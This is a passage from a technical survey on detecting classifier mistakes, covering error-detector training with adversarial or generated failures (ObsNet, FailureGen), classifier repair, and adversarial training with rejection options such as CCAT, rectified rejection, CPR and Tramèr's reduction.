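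Corbière found that adding training samples can help or hurt in a related task, detecting outliers with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. One uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.806 when training included no outliers. Adding outliers from CIFAR-100 raised it to 0.926, but adding images of house numbers lowered it to 0.785, so unsuitable samples can be worse than none. The experiment doesn't test his proposal, because the outliers were collected, not generated, and the task was different.

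### How much could better samples achieve?

Even an unlimited supply of realistic errors would not let a classifier flag every mistake. Rabanser and Papernot analyse the *selective-classification gap*, which is how much less accurate the accepted predictions are at each coverage than they would be under a perfect ranking.

In the earlier example, a classifier made five predictions and got the second and fifth most confident ones wrong. At a coverage of 3/5, a perfect ranking would accept only the three correct predictions, so its accuracy would be 1. The actual accuracy is 2/3, which leaves a gap of 1/3. The gap is 1/2 at a coverage of 2/5 and zero at the other three coverages. The average gap over all five coverages is 0.167, which is the excess AURC calculated in the previous section.

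Rabanser and Papernot prove that five terms together limit how large the measured gap $\hat{\Delta}$ can be at any given coverage:

$$\hat{\Delta} \le E_{\text{rank}} + E_{\text{approx}} + E_{\text{stat}} + E_{\text{misc}} + E_{\text{Bayes}}.$$

*Ranking error*, $E_{\text{rank}}$, arises when the confidence score does not rank inputs by their true chance of being classified correctly. This is the part that an auxiliary detector can reduce, and Rabanser and Papernot list ConfidNet among the tools for it. To see how much it could be reduced, they held out 20% of the training images and trained a small network on the classifier's features to predict its errors. On CIFAR-10, it predicted errors hardly any better than the maximum softmax score. On CIFAR-100 and on StanfordCars, which has 196 classes of car, it did considerably better.

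This could mean that a CIFAR-10 classifier's features contain little further information about its mistakes, in which case manufactured errors would not help a detector that uses those features. But the shortage of errors could also explain the result, since a classifier with 95% accuracy would make only about 500 errors on the 10,000 held-out images. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment with many more real errors.

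*Approximation error*, $E_{\text{approx}}$, comes from the limits of the classifier, for example when the network is too small to learn the classes well. An auxiliary detector can't reduce it because the classifier stays frozen. Training the classifier on generated samples might reduce it, and Rabanser and Papernot recommend augmentation, including Mixup and CutMix, for this purpose. They also note that strong augmentation can make selective classification worse for some minority classes, and that training methods such as Mixup change both accuracy and ranking, so it is hard to tell which part of the gap has shrunk.

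The *statistical* term, $E_{\text{stat}}$, reflects the limited size of the evaluation set. It shrinks with the square root of that size, so halving it takes four times as many labelled test examples. Extra training samples don't reduce it. The *miscellaneous* term, $E_{\text{misc}}$, covers imperfect optimisation and differences between training and test conditions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the gap grew with the severity of the corruption. Generated samples might help with such differences if they resemble the test conditions.

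*Bayes noise*, $E_{\text{Bayes}}$, is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal classifier because the input doesn't determine the label. Suppose 100 photographs are so blurred that each is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. A classifier that answers "cat" every time will be right on about 50 of them. A perfect ranking would accept those 50 answers and withhold the rest, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two groups, so no classifier can learn the difference from training samples.

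A classifier can still learn to withhold all 100 ambiguous photographs. The noise term is an average over accepted inputs only, so withholding ambiguous ones lowers it. At full coverage every input is accepted, so a better confidence score can't change the noise term. Generated samples that lie between two classes may help, since they could teach the classifier to give ambiguous photographs a low score even though it cannot learn their labels.

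## Can failures produced on purpose train a separate error detector?

Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) had already trained an auxiliary detector on manufactured errors when Corbière proposed the idea in his thesis. *Triggering Failures* deals with semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, building and so on. The group mainly wanted to detect outliers, which are objects that no training label covers, such as an animal on the road. But their detector, ObsNet, learns to predict whether a label is wrong, so it also applies to ordinary mistakes, and they tested it on both.

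### An observer and its attacks

Besnier and colleagues start from a trained segmentation network, SegNet, and freeze its parameters. They then train a second network, ObsNet, which has the same architecture and starts from a copy of SegNet's parameters. ObsNet takes as input the photograph and the outputs of several of SegNet's internal layers. For each pixel, it outputs a number $o$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that SegNet's label is wrong.

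SegNet makes few errors on its training photographs, so the researchers produce more with a *local adversarial attack*. They pick a region of random shape and change the pixels inside it by one step of the fast gradient sign method:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\text{Seg}(x), y)\big)\, \Omega(x).$$

$L$ is SegNet's classification loss for the true labels $y$. The attack uses the gradient to move each pixel value in the direction that increases this loss. $\Omega$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, a value of 0.50 inside the region becomes 0.48 or 0.52. In practice, Besnier and colleagues either lower the probability of the class that SegNet predicts or raise the probability of another class chosen at random.

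SegNet then labels the altered photograph, and a pixel counts as wrong if its label differs from its true class. Suppose the region covers 400 pixels of road and SegNet now labels 350 of them "pavement". Those 350 become "wrong" examples, but the other 50 remain "right" even though the attack altered them too. ObsNet therefore can't predict every target correctly just by detecting altered pixels.

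With $e = 1$ for a wrong pixel and $e = 0$ for a right one, the loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{Obs}} = -e \log o - (1 - e) \log(1 - o).$$

If the label is wrong, a detector output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The researchers give misclassified pixels two or three times the weight of correct ones because errors are still the minority.

Both measures make errors count for more in training than they would in normal driving, so $o$ may overestimate the probability of an error. The ranking can still improve. On one of the test sets below, adding the attacks raised AUROC from 0.891 to 0.909, but a variant of the calibration error also rose, from 0.396 to 0.446.

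The shape of the attacked region matters because an unknown object also occupies one connected part of the picture. On the same test set, attacking every pixel gave an AUROC of 0.895 and attacking scattered pixels gave 0.892, which is hardly better than no attack. Only attacks on a connected region or on all the pixels of one class came close to 0.909.

### What the attacks contributed

Three of the test sets contain unknown objects. CamVid has 367 training and 233 test photographs, and Besnier and colleagues pasted one animal into each test photograph. StreetHazards has 5,125 training and 1,500 test images of computer-generated streets, with 250 kinds of strange object, including dinosaurs and UFOs. BDD Anomaly is a set of real photographs, and its unknown objects are motorcycles and trains, which appear in none of the 6,688 training images.

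SegNet has no class for animals, so any label it gives an animal pixel is a mistake. The results on these three sets appear to count these pixels together with ordinary mistakes. Only the last column of the table, for CamVid without the animals, measures ordinary mistakes alone. All values are AUROC.

| Method | CamVid with animals | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly | CamVid, ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
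| Maximum softmax score | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.844 |
| ConfidNet | 0.851 | 0.903 | 0.819 | 0.886 |
| Ensemble of 3 networks | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.823 | 0.881 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.901 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.885 |
| ObsNet without attacks | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.817 | not reported |
| ObsNet with attacks | 0.909 | 0.927 | 0.828 | 0.903 |

The attacks raised AUROC by 1.8, 3.0 and 1.1 points on the three sets with unknown objects. On StreetHazards and BDD Anomaly, ObsNet without attacks was slightly worse than ConfidNet, so the attacks account for its lead there. They also lowered FPR95 on all three, from 54.2% to 44.6% on CamVid with animals. (Besnier and colleagues' description suggests that their FPR95 is the share of correct pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of the wrong ones, which reverses the usual roles.)

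However, most of the gain over the maximum softmax score comes from the observer itself. On CamVid with animals, ObsNet without attacks was 5.9 points better than the softmax score, and the attacks added 1.8. Access to SegNet's internal layers matters far more than either. Without it, and without attacks, AUROC dropped from 0.891 to 0.744, well below the softmax score.

The measured benefit of the attacks may also be slightly overstated. The researchers compared ten combinations of attack type and region on CamVid with animals, and used the best one in their main results. The animals appear only in the test photographs, so the researchers seem to have chosen the attack on the same data they used to evaluate it. They report no repeated training runs, and ObsNet's lead over Monte Carlo dropout is only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Speed is a stronger argument for ObsNet, because dropout needs 50 passes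 through the network and took 21 times as long.

On ordinary mistakes, ObsNet trained with attacks leads ConfidNet by 1.7 points and the softmax score by 5.9. This result bears most directly on misclassification detection, but there is no matching result for ObsNet trained without attacks. ObsNet is much larger than ConfidNet and has access to more of the main network, so it might lead even without manufactured errors. The missing comparison would take little work, since the researchers already had the photographs, the code and an ObsNet trained without attacks.

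Some indirect evidence suggests that manufactured errors help when real ones are scarce. Besnier and colleagues repeated the BDD Anomaly test with DeepLab v3+, a more recent segmentation network. ConfidNet had beaten the softmax score by 1.8 points with SegNet but was now 0.5 points worse. ObsNet with attacks still beat the softmax score by 1.6 points. The researchers attribute ConfidNet's decline to having fewer errors to learn from. This is plausible, but again they did not train ObsNet without attacks on this network.

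ObsNet detects attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.914 on CamVid photographs containing an attacked square, compared with 0.885 for Monte Carlo dropout. Training on attacks also improved its results on three test sets without adversarial noise, including the photographs with animals, so at least part of what it learned must carry over to natural inputs, not just to attacked ones. It is still unclear whether this helps ObsNet detect ordinary mistakes, unknown objects or both.

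### The spectral monitor

A more recent detector is trained on examples that get harder in stages, ending with attacks. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports an AUROC of 79.0 out of 100 on CIFAR-10, while seven existing methods score between 32.7 and 55.7. If this were right, the detector would be a large advance on the maximum softmax score, which reached only 50.5.

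The main classifier is a frozen ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy. The monitor takes its activations at five depths and summarises each using frequency content, wavelets (which describe patterns at several scales) and simple statistics such as mean and variance. A small recurrent network processes the five summaries in order and outputs the probability that the classifier's prediction is wrong.

| Epochs | Training examples |
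|---|---|
| 1–10 | Correct and wrong predictions on the validation set |
| 11–20 | Images with added rotation, shifts or random noise |
| 21–30 | Adversarial examples from a one-step and a ten-step attack |
| 31–40 | 50% natural, 30% adversarial, 20% rotated, shifted or noisy |

Arunan trained the monitor three times with different random seeds. The AUROCs were 90.9, 50.0 and 96.2, so the reported 79.0 ± 25.3 is an average of two apparent successes and one complete failure. The monitor scored 51.9 with a ResNet-18 as the main classifier.

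The baselines are the bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.1 for the maximum softmax score of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.3% accuracy, almost the same as Arunan's. Even on damaged CIFAR-100 images, which are much harder, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 79 for the softmax score of a ResNet-18, and 71 on the images with added noise.

This study found a much lower score than others did on the same task. Arunan attributes this to ordinary mistakes being harder to detect than outliers, because correct and wrong predictions come from the same kind of data. But that is true of every study of misclassification detection, so it can't explain the difference.

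Chance is not a good explanation either, since AUROC should vary by only a point or two with about 600 mistakes per 10,000 images. The rounding problem that Jaeger and colleagues found is also unlikely to be the cause, because the energy score uses the raw scores and still did badly, at 52.9.

That leaves a fault in how Arunan ran or scored the baselines as the most likely explanation, though the paper doesn't give enough detail to identify it. One clue is that Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, has an AUROC of 32.7. An AUROC that far below 50 means that the score carries information but in the wrong direction. Reversing it would give 67.3, better than any other baseline.

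The monitor's own results may be too high for a different reason. Arunan trains it on correct and wrong predictions from the validation set and evaluates it on mistakes from the same set, without mentioning whether the training and evaluation images are separate. A monitor with 1.3 million parameters could memorise which few hundred images the classifier got wrong. The softmax score cannot benefit this way because it doesn't learn from those images. Validation AUROC also determines when training stops, which would favour the monitor even if the training and evaluation images were separate.

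The results give little support to the proposed mechanism. Arunan defines *spectral drift* as the difference in frequency content between successive layers, and finds that it averages 6.99 for wrong predictions and 6.86 for correct ones. If both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, the reported effect size of 0.16 standard deviations corresponds to an AUROC of about 54.5. Removing the frequency features from the monitor raised its AUROC from 90.9 to 95.8, though Arunan cautions that the two versions were trained for different numbers of epochs.

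These experiments don't show what the adversarial examples contributed, because Arunan never trained the monitor without them. Some runs may not have used them at all. The attacks begin at epoch 21, but training stops early if validation AUROC doesn't improve for five epochs (or ten, according to another passage). With a limit of five, a run that reached its best result by epoch 15 would have ended before the first adversarial example.

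### Generated videos of robot failures

Real robot failures are even harder to collect, because each one requires a physical run that goes wrong. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) generates videos of failures instead. All three researchers work for NVIDIA, and their method uses the company's own Cosmos models.

Their two-armed robot picks up a reel with one arm, passes it to the other and places it on a stack. They recorded 80 runs, of which 45 succeeded. In the others, the robot missed the reel, let it slip or dropped it during the handover.

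To make a new failure, the motion from a failed run, the *donor*, is inserted into a successful run, the *host*. A world model, a network that generates video from a starting image and a sequence of movements, produces a 3.2-second clip of what would happen. For example, the donor might show a reel falling outside the bin, and the clip shows a different reel falling onto the table in the host's scene.

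The transferred motion does not always cause the same failure, and sometimes it causes none. Santhosh and colleagues therefore label each clip by what it shows, using language models that can interpret images and human reviewers who check the videos. They selected 75 failure clips from 108 candidates, of which 69 showed the intended failure and 6 showed a different one.

The detector takes in 1.2 seconds of video at a time and predicts whether a failure is in progress. One version was trained on 66 real runs, and another on the same runs plus the 75 clips. Both were tested on a separate recording session with 41 successful runs and 33 runs containing 36 failures in total.

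| Training | Failures detected | Average precision | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs, equal numbers of positive and negative examples | 21 of 36 | 0.31 | 4 of 41 |
| Real runs, five negatives per positive | 28 of 36 | 0.41 | 5 of 41 |
| Real runs and generated clips | 33 of 36 | 0.51 | 0 of 41 |

The detector trained with generated clips did better on every measure when tested on real failures, but the three versions also differed in their number of negative examples (105, 525 and 233) and maximum number of updates (135, 400 and 295). Such choices can matter a lot, as the versions in the first two rows used the same real failures but differed by seven detections. The version with generated clips made five more. A version with the same negatives and number of updates, but with repeated real failures in place of the generated ones, would better show how much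 the clips contributed.

The evaluation labels are another source of doubt. Santhosh and colleagues corrected some of them and excluded some recordings after inspecting false positives. They scored every version on the same final labels, but these changes could still favour the version whose false alarms they inspected most closely.

They also tried the method on three tasks from ViFailback, a public collection of robot failures, with two sizes of a vision-language model as the detector. Accuracy rose in five of the six combinations of task and model. The largest gain was from 84.4% to 97.0%, for the smaller model on a task of putting a can in a drawer. On a task with test tubes and a rack, the smaller model stayed at 58.5% and the larger one rose from 49.6% to 54.1%, so neither became accurate enough to be useful.

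*FailureGen* shows that generated failures can plausibly help a detector, but detecting a failed action is a different problem from detecting a wrong prediction. A dropped reel is visible in the video, and a person can label it without knowing anything about the program that controls the robot. Labeling a prediction "wrong" requires knowing the classifier's output as well as the image, because one classifier may misclassify a picture of an ape that another classifies correctly.

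The robot detector is itself a classifier, with the classes "failure" and "no failure", and the three failures it missed are among its misclassifications. The generated clips served as ordinary data augmentation, so the detector was not trained to recognise when its own prediction about a video is unreliable.

The two problems also differ in how easily one can check a generated example. Reviewers can watch a clip and see whether the robot dropped the reel, although they can't easily tell whether the physics is realistic. Running a classifier on a generated image shows its prediction, but judging whether that prediction is wrong requires knowing the image's true class, and the image may not show the class that was requested.

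### Repairing the classifier instead

Researchers who find an input that a classifier gets wrong can also add it to the training data with its correct label. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) did this in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, using failures they found by generating images from text.

In one study, researchers prompted a text-to-image model for images such as "a realistic photograph of a fly" and ran an ImageNet classifier on the results. When the classifier made a mistake, a captioning model described the picture, and the researchers generated more images from that description to see whether the mistake recurred. A ResNet-50 mistook 0.0014% of the generated flies for bees, but 0.72%, about 500 times as many, when the caption placed the fly on a flower. The pattern also appeared in a small sample of real photographs from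 an image search, where the classifier mistook none of 30 flies for bees, compared with two of 30 flies on flowers.

Wiles and colleagues started from captions of difficult real images and generated 9,536 images that a vision transformer misclassified. They added 80% of these images to the training data, at 5% of each batch, and trained the network again from five random seeds. Accuracy on the remaining generated failures rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6% to 82.1%.

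This change is much larger than any the error detectors achieved, but it was measured on generated images. Wiles and colleagues did not test the retrained network on real photographs of the same kinds of failure. They also don't say whether images generated from the same caption could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier than it looks.

Some of the "failures" may be mistakes by the generator. In a check of 2,000 images, 1.45% showed an object from the wrong family of classes, and keeping only the images that the classifier gets "wrong" concentrates these cases. Suppose the generator makes 10,000 images and draws the wrong object in 145 of them. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of the others, that gives 197 real failures, so up to 42% of the collected images would have a wrong label. The actual share could be much lower, since the researchers chose captions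 to cause many real failures. Training on the mislabeled images teaches the wrong class to a classifier being repaired, and teaches an error detector to flag correct predictions.

Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, tested a repair on real images. They collected the ImageNet photographs that a classifier got wrong and set half of them aside. For the other half, they used a vision-language model to identify unusual backgrounds, such as a jungle behind a wallet, and generated new images of each class with those backgrounds. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer.

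After this repair, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 27% of the set-aside failures. Repairing it with images generated from the class name alone, with no background specified, fixed only 11%, so matching the kind of failure seems to help. But accuracy on 20,000 other photographs rose only from 76.3% to 76.7%. Fixing 27% of the errors there without causing new ones would have raised accuracy by about 6.4 points. The actual gain of 0.4 points suggests that the repaired classifier got about 6% of the photographs wrong after previously getting them right. Testing only on old failures can't reveal these new mistakes.

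### When to repair and when to flag

A failure is better used to retrain the classifier than to train a detector if the correct class is known, the image contains enough information to recognise it, and retraining does little damage elsewhere. Flies on flowers, which the classifier mistakes for bees, are a good example. A detector that learned to flag the prediction "bee" whenever there is a flower would also flag most real bees. To flag only the flies, it would have to tell flies from bees. It would then make more sense to teach the classifier the difference, because a repaired classifier gives the answer directly, without a person having to check a flag.

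When no correct answer is available, generated failures are better used to train an error detector than to retrain the classifier. SegNet has no class for animals, so retraining it with its existing classes would not let it label an animal correctly. Nor would retraining help a classifier label a photograph too blurred to show whether it contains a cat or a dog. Flagging errors is also the only option for a hospital or carmaker that cannot retrain the classifier it uses.

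Retraining the classifier on generated failures can also lower its accuracy on normal inputs. When Besnier and colleagues trained SegNet on local attacks with correct labels, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9% on CamVid with animals, from 87.9% to 85.1% on StreetHazards and from 87.0% to 85.9% on BDD Anomaly. ObsNet used the same kind of attacks without changing SegNet's labels. Wiles and colleagues lost only half a point on ImageNet. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the gap, but adversarial examples look like a poor choice for repair if accuracy on normal inputs is the priority. The segmentation experiment doesn't show which use of the attacks is better for flagging mistakes, because Besnier and colleagues report only the retrained networks' accuracy, not how well their confidence scores rank errors.

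It is better to repair the classifier before training a separate error detector, because retraining changes the classifier's mistakes and some of the detector's training labels would then be wrong. Repair can also make the detector's task harder. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) avoids training the main classifier on attacks, arguing that this makes the internal activations for attacked and clean inputs more alike. That argument is about detecting attacks, and none of these studies tested whether it also holds for ordinary mistakes.

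## Can a classifier learn to reject adversarial examples, and does that expose ordinary mistakes?

ObsNet learned from adversarial examples while the classifier it monitored stayed frozen. Researchers can also train the classifier itself on such examples, using either the correct labels or soft labels that lower its confidence. With soft labels, the classifier will still sometimes get an attacked image wrong, but the goal is to make its confidence low enough for a threshold to catch the mistake. The same training would help detect ordinary misclassifications if the classifier then had low confidence in those too.

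### Teaching the correct label

Standard adversarial training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly. Let $f_k(x; w)$ be the probability that a network with parameters $w$ gives to class $k$, and let $L$ be the classification loss. Training solves

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta; w),\, y\big)\right],$$

where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change. Pixel values again run from 0 to 1.

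The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the change that gives the true class the lowest probability. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. Finding the exact worst change is too hard when the classifier is a neural network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small steps, each like the single step used for ObsNet, and moves the result back inside the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

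Training on attacked images has two known drawbacks, both of which Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) measured on CIFAR-10 in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. First, it raises the error rate on unaltered images, which was 8.3% after ordinary training, 16.6% after training on half unaltered and half attacked images, and 19.4% after training on attacked images alone. Second, the protection weakens quickly when attacks exceed the size limit used in training. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.06 instead of 0.03, their success rate against the half-and-half network rose from 62.7% to 93.7%.

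A toy example from the same paper shows how accuracy can suffer. Suppose there are only two photographs, an ape and a bear, and they differ by exactly $\varepsilon$. An attack can then turn either into the other, so the training data contain both images with both labels. If 70% of the photographs are apes, the network does best by always answering "ape" and is wrong on the other 30%, whereas ordinary training would separate the two perfectly.

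### Teaching doubt

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT, also attacks half of the images in each batch, but it changes both the attack and the target. The attack maximises the confidence in a wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{k \ne y} \; f_k(x+\delta; w).$$

A classifier that can decline to answer has different weaknesses from one that must always answer. Suppose an attack on a glioma scan reduces the probability of glioma to 0.01 and leaves 0.33 for each of the other three classes. This would be a great success by the standard attack's objective, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.6 would withhold the prediction. An attack that leaves glioma at 0.10 and raises meningioma to 0.88 is more dangerous because the classifier would give the wrong answer.

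The target for the attacked image is a mixture of the correct label and an even spread over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and $\rho$ controls how fast the target becomes even. Stutz and colleagues use $\rho = 10$. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the targets are:

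| Largest pixel change | $\lambda$ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.010 |
| 0.003 | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A change of 0.003 lowers the target for the true class to 0.41 with $\rho = 10$, but only to 0.91 with $\rho = 1$.

Stutz and colleagues expect low confidence to extend to attacks that the network never met in training. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to be confident in "ape" everywhere near an ape and in "bear" everywhere near a bear. These predictions conflict further out, where the two regions meet, whereas low confidence can extend outwards from both without contradiction. The training target is already spread evenly across the classes at the largest perturbation used in training, so nothing in training rewards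 the network for becoming confident again beyond it. In the toy example, CCAT classifies both photographs correctly.

This is an argument about how networks tend to extrapolate, not a guarantee. To illustrate it, the researchers gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7. The CCAT network was confident only near the two ends, while the network with standard adversarial training was confident throughout, even on blends that looked like neither digit.

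For the main test, they trained only on pixel changes of up to 0.03 and set each threshold to accept 99% of the correct predictions on unaltered images. They then ran up to seven kinds of attack, many of them repeatedly from different starting points, and counted an image as a failure if any attack produced a wrong answer that passed the threshold. The table gives the error rates in percent. They trained both methods on half unaltered and half attacked images.

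| Permitted change | SVHN, standard | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by up to 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Every pixel by up to 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Euclidean length of the change up to 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Sum of all changes up to 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
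| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The low confidence extended to unfamiliar attacks, and on SVHN the difference was very large. On CIFAR-10, CCAT was slightly worse against the attack used in training and hardly better when that attack was twice as strong. It still failed on more than half of the images under five of the six kinds of attack.

### What should it cost to reject a slightly altered image?

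CCAT has no penalty for rejecting an attacked image, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this makes the classifier reject images it could have classified correctly. If a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign because of slight noise, a person may have to take over. On MNIST, they found that changes of at most 0.02 per pixel were enough to make CCAT reject 99.3% of the test images. This is unsurprising given the target formula, because with the limit of 0.3 that Stutz and colleagues used on MNIST, a change of 0.02 already lowers the target for the true class to 0.55.

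Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, assign the same fixed cost to every rejection. ATRO stands for adversarial training with a rejection option, and it trains a separate rejection function $r$ together with the classifier $f$. In the version for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and the system rejects when $r(x) \le 0$. The loss is

$$\ell(x, y) = \mathbb{1}[y f(x) \le 0]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x) > 0] + c\,\mathbb{1}[r(x) \le 0],$$

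so an accepted mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, as in Chow's rule. Training minimises the worst value of this loss within the permitted change. If $c$ is 0.2, an attack that produces an accepted mistake costs 1, and one that only causes a rejection costs 0.2, whether it changed the pixels by a thousandth or by the full limit.

A separate rejection function can, in principle, reject inputs that no confidence threshold would catch, such as the image that a network confidently labels "adult" because of a suit. But the loss above jumps between fixed values, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Kato and colleagues replace it with a smoother upper bound, and note that extending the method beyond two classes needs some improvisation. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested ATRO on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.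 Its accepted predictions were less accurate than those of any other method tested, at 73.4% on unaltered images and 36.0% under attack. The way Pang, Zhang and colleagues adapted ATRO to ten classes may be partly responsible.

Pang and colleagues propose *rectified rejection*. They point out that a network with adversarial training classifies more than half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it makes more sense to reject the images it gets wrong than all the images that someone has altered. This makes their goal the same as that of misclassification detection. They even use ConfidNet's target, the probability $p_y(x)$ that the classifier gives to the true class. Their score multiplies the maximum softmax score by a correction $A(x)$ between 0 and 1:

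$$\text{R-Con}(x) = \max_k p_k(x) \cdot A(x).$$

A small extra network computes the correction $A$ from the classifier's features. For the brain scan with probabilities of 0.61 for glioma and 0.22 for meningioma, the ideal correction is 1 if the scan shows a glioma and 0.22/0.61, or 0.36, if it shows a meningioma. The classifier and the extra network train together on attacked images, on which the classifier makes many more mistakes than on unaltered training images. However, a large enough network can learn to classify even its attacked training images correctly, which leaves no mistakes to learn from.

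The paper proves that the two scores together can separate correct predictions from wrong ones. If $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value and the classifier only accepts inputs whose maximum softmax score is above $1/(2-\xi)$, then R-Con is above 1/2 for every accepted prediction that is correct and below 1/2 for every one that is wrong. With $\xi = 0.2$, the correction $A(x)$ may be off by up to 0.1, and the softmax threshold is about 0.56. But nobody can check how close $A(x)$ is to its ideal value on a new input without knowing the true class, and it is likely to be far off when the classifier makes a confident mistake.

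Rectified rejection has no explicit penalty for rejecting an altered image. Its target discourages such rejections indirectly, because $p_y(x)$ stays high if the classifier still gives the correct answer with confidence. Under attacks of the strength used in training, rectified rejection reached an AUROC of 0.776 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.768 for the maximum softmax score of a network with standard adversarial training.

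Chen and colleagues make the cost depend on the size of the change. Rejecting an unaltered image costs 1, the same as a mistake, and the cost falls as the change $r$ grows. One of their cost functions is

$$\ell^{\text{rej}}(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t.$$

With $t = 2$, rejecting an image after a quarter of the permitted change gives a loss of 0.56, and rejecting it after the full change gives a loss of 0. The *total robust loss* is the highest loss an attack can cause on an image, through either a mistake or a rejection, averaged over the test images.

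Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) adds a check to an adversarially trained network when it is in use. For each new input, CPR records the predicted class, then attacks the input within a small radius and rejects it if the prediction changes. It therefore accepts only inputs that lie some distance from the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 0.0055, which rejects about 5% of the correctly classified images, and the check takes ten gradient steps per input. Training doesn't use the cost function, so the same system can be evaluated under several of them.

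The table gives the total robust loss on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. The attacks in the last column are twice as strong as those in training.

| Method | Rejecting altered images is free | Cost falls with the change ($t = 2$) | Same cost, stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, softmax threshold | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.895 |
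| TRADES, softmax threshold | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| Rectified rejection | 0.512 | 0.518 | 0.887 |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.836 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.787 |

Across five cost functions, Chen and colleagues report that CPR reduced the loss by at least 12.8% relative to the best competing method, and by at least 7.3% under the stronger attacks. Despite this improvement, a loss of 0.438 still means that attacks succeed on a large share of the images. In the table, CCAT's loss rises from 0.723 to 0.984 when rejecting slightly altered images is penalized. Rectified rejection's loss barely changes, so it does not seem to share CCAT's tendency to reject such images.

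### Tramèr's reduction

Noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than working out what it originally showed. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for attacks of limited size, this advantage is at most a factor of two in attack size.

Suppose a system classifies an unaltered image correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects and still withstands attacks of up to $\varepsilon/2$:

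1. Run the system on the attacked image. If it accepts, use its answer.
2. If it rejects, search within $\varepsilon/2$ of the attacked image for any image that it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the input and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from the original, and every accepted answer within that distance is correct, so the new classifier is correct too.

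Conversely, a classifier that withstands attacks of up to $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector for attacks of up to $\varepsilon$ if it rejects every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of an image it classifies differently. CPR uses essentially this rule, but searches for such images with PGD instead of exhaustively.

Tramèr applied the result to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for changes of Euclidean length up to 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a length of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Either the detector implied a breakthrough in robust classification that its inventors hadn't recognized, or they tested it with attacks that were too weak.

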